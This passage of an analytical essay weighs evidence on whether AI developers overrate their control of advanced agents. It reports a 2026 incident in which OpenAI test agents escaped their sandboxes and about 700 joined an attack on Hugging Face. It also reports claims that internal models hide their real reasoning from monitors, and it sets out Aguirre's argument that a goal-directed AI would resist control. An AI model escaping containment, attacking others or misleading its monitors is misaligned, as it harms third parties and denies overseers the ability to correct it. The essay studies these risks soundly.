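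By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents.

### What employees fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

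Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. They were directly accusing the executives of overrating their control, but Mills does not name her sources, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. We also don't know what probabilities the executives would give, so we can't tell whether they think the models are safer than their staff do or are more willing to accept the same risk.

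The companies did not reply that everything was under control. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the hardest safety work still lay ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

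Neither reply rules out that a company can admit control is difficult and still overrate its ability to recognise when it should stop. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were using Artifactory in ways nobody had intended, but still judged that the test could continue.

### The case for confidence

There are good arguments that developers can control their systems, even after the Hugging Face attack. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary security faults that engineers know how to fix. Agents shared login credentials, a package store called Artifactory connected sandboxes that should have been separate, and nobody had switched on the monitors. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment and required monitoring for its more capable models.

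Training can also make models behave better. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that they had trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from acting, but the training still cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. This matters for c because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, and they may not need to if good behaviour carries over.

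OpenAI reports that some agents found the message board in July but declined to take part. One described the activity in its written reasoning as "clearly unethical". These agents were also running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so their refusal did not depend on containment. If developers could make such refusals routine, they would rely less on sandboxes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument for confidence in human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to learn to manage it. They also argue that a company can control a system even if it doesn't have the right goals, by restricting what it can access, auditing and monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising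 AI, and they think businesses will insist on good supervision because badly controlled systems make too many costly mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass its human supervisors, because people have always extended their abilities with tools and can now use AI the same way. If supervisors become more capable along with the systems they supervise, today's methods of control can improve at a similar pace. On this view, c could be high, and developers might even underrate it, as people with a lot of control tended to do in the experiments.

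The Hugging Face incident fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. OpenAI believes that familiar measures, such as monitoring and limits on access, would have caught the agents. But it already had some of these measures and did not apply them to a test of unusually capable agents. The commercial incentive that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is also weaker for an internal test, which has no customers to complain.

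### The case against it

The evidence from training and testing has limits too. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer could therefore see the score rise and wrongly conclude that it had gained control. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but about 700 others still took part. Misbehaviour in one run out of a hundred might be tolerable in an office product, but not in a system that could disable a rival's armed forces.

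Mills reports that Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by Amodei, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Monitoring may also become less useful as models improve. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave their real reasoning out of what they write, or produce a misleading version that satisfies human monitors. A company that judges its control by reading that reasoning could be falsely reassured.

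Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that nobody could keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. He argues that an AI with its own goals would have reasons to resist such control, and would be faster and better at strategy than its supervisors.

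Aguirre thinks control would fail even if the AI wanted to cooperate. He compares its human supervisors to a chief executive who lives in slow motion while everyone else in the company works at normal speed. Even loyal staff would make hundreds of decisions in the time the executive took to understand one. The executive would have to either approve decisions without understanding them or slow the company so much that a competitor overtook it. Racing adds to the pressure to hand over decisions.

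Aguirre's argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and its conclusion depends on a large gap in ability between people and AI. It also sets a demanding standard for control. A government keeps some control of its army without understanding every order, and an AI developer or government might be satisfied with a system it could reliably shut down. But the first part of the argument also applies to shutdown.

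Aguirre and *AI as Normal Technology* therefore disagree mainly about how far AI will surpass its supervisors. Recent progress makes a large gap easier to imagine. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Being better than people at mathematics doesn't enable a system to escape their control. Computers can check a proof that no person could have found, but supervisors have no equally dependable way to check a system's intentions.

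### When stated confidence changes

OpenAI's statements have changed, whereas bad news should have had little effect on what developers say if they had a fixed illusion of control. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they wanted to build superintelligence despite its dangers because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult.

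On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in AI's abilities, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

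That warning is close to Aguirre's point about the slow-motion executive. We cannot infer from it what Altman and Brockman now think c is, or what they thought it was in 2023. Pressure from employees or governments could have changed their public position, and a company gives up little by calling for shared limits until others accept them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said that laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

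OpenAI's actions after the Hugging Face attack are better evidence that its beliefs changed. It paused one kind of training on its latest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and in August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. Delays can put a company behind its competitors, so one that still trusted its earlier methods would have had less reason to accept them, though it might have done so to protect its reputation.

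OpenAI could have become less confident after the attack and still be overconfident, for example if it lowered its estimate of c from 0.95 to 0.8 when the true figure was 0.5. The attack also provided unusually clear feedback. Cotra fears that future agents may hide their activities better, so that companies get no such warning before it is too late.

### Whom the evidence convicts

The evidence shows that between May and July 2026, OpenAI overrated how well it could isolate its agents during its own tests. Its decisions to continue in June and restart in July indicate that its staff believed the agents could be contained, and the agents' repeated escapes show that they were wrong. It is harder to say whether the staff overestimated their own precautions or didn't know enough about the agents.

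This incident does not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's c, because the agents were far less capable than a system that could decide a race between great powers, and OpenAI had deliberately removed many of its safeguards. But its staff will also have to judge the safety of more capable systems, and the incident weakens the assumption that a developer will notice trouble in time to switch a system off.

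The evidence that Anthropic overrates its control is weaker. The company publicly stresses how much safety work remains, and although its employees have fears, there is no record of what its executives privately expected.

Governments have not yet had a comparable test. Trump's reported remark sounds overconfident, but no one has seen a president try to control an AI system that resisted correction. These incidents and statements also don't show what Chinese companies or officials believe about their own control.
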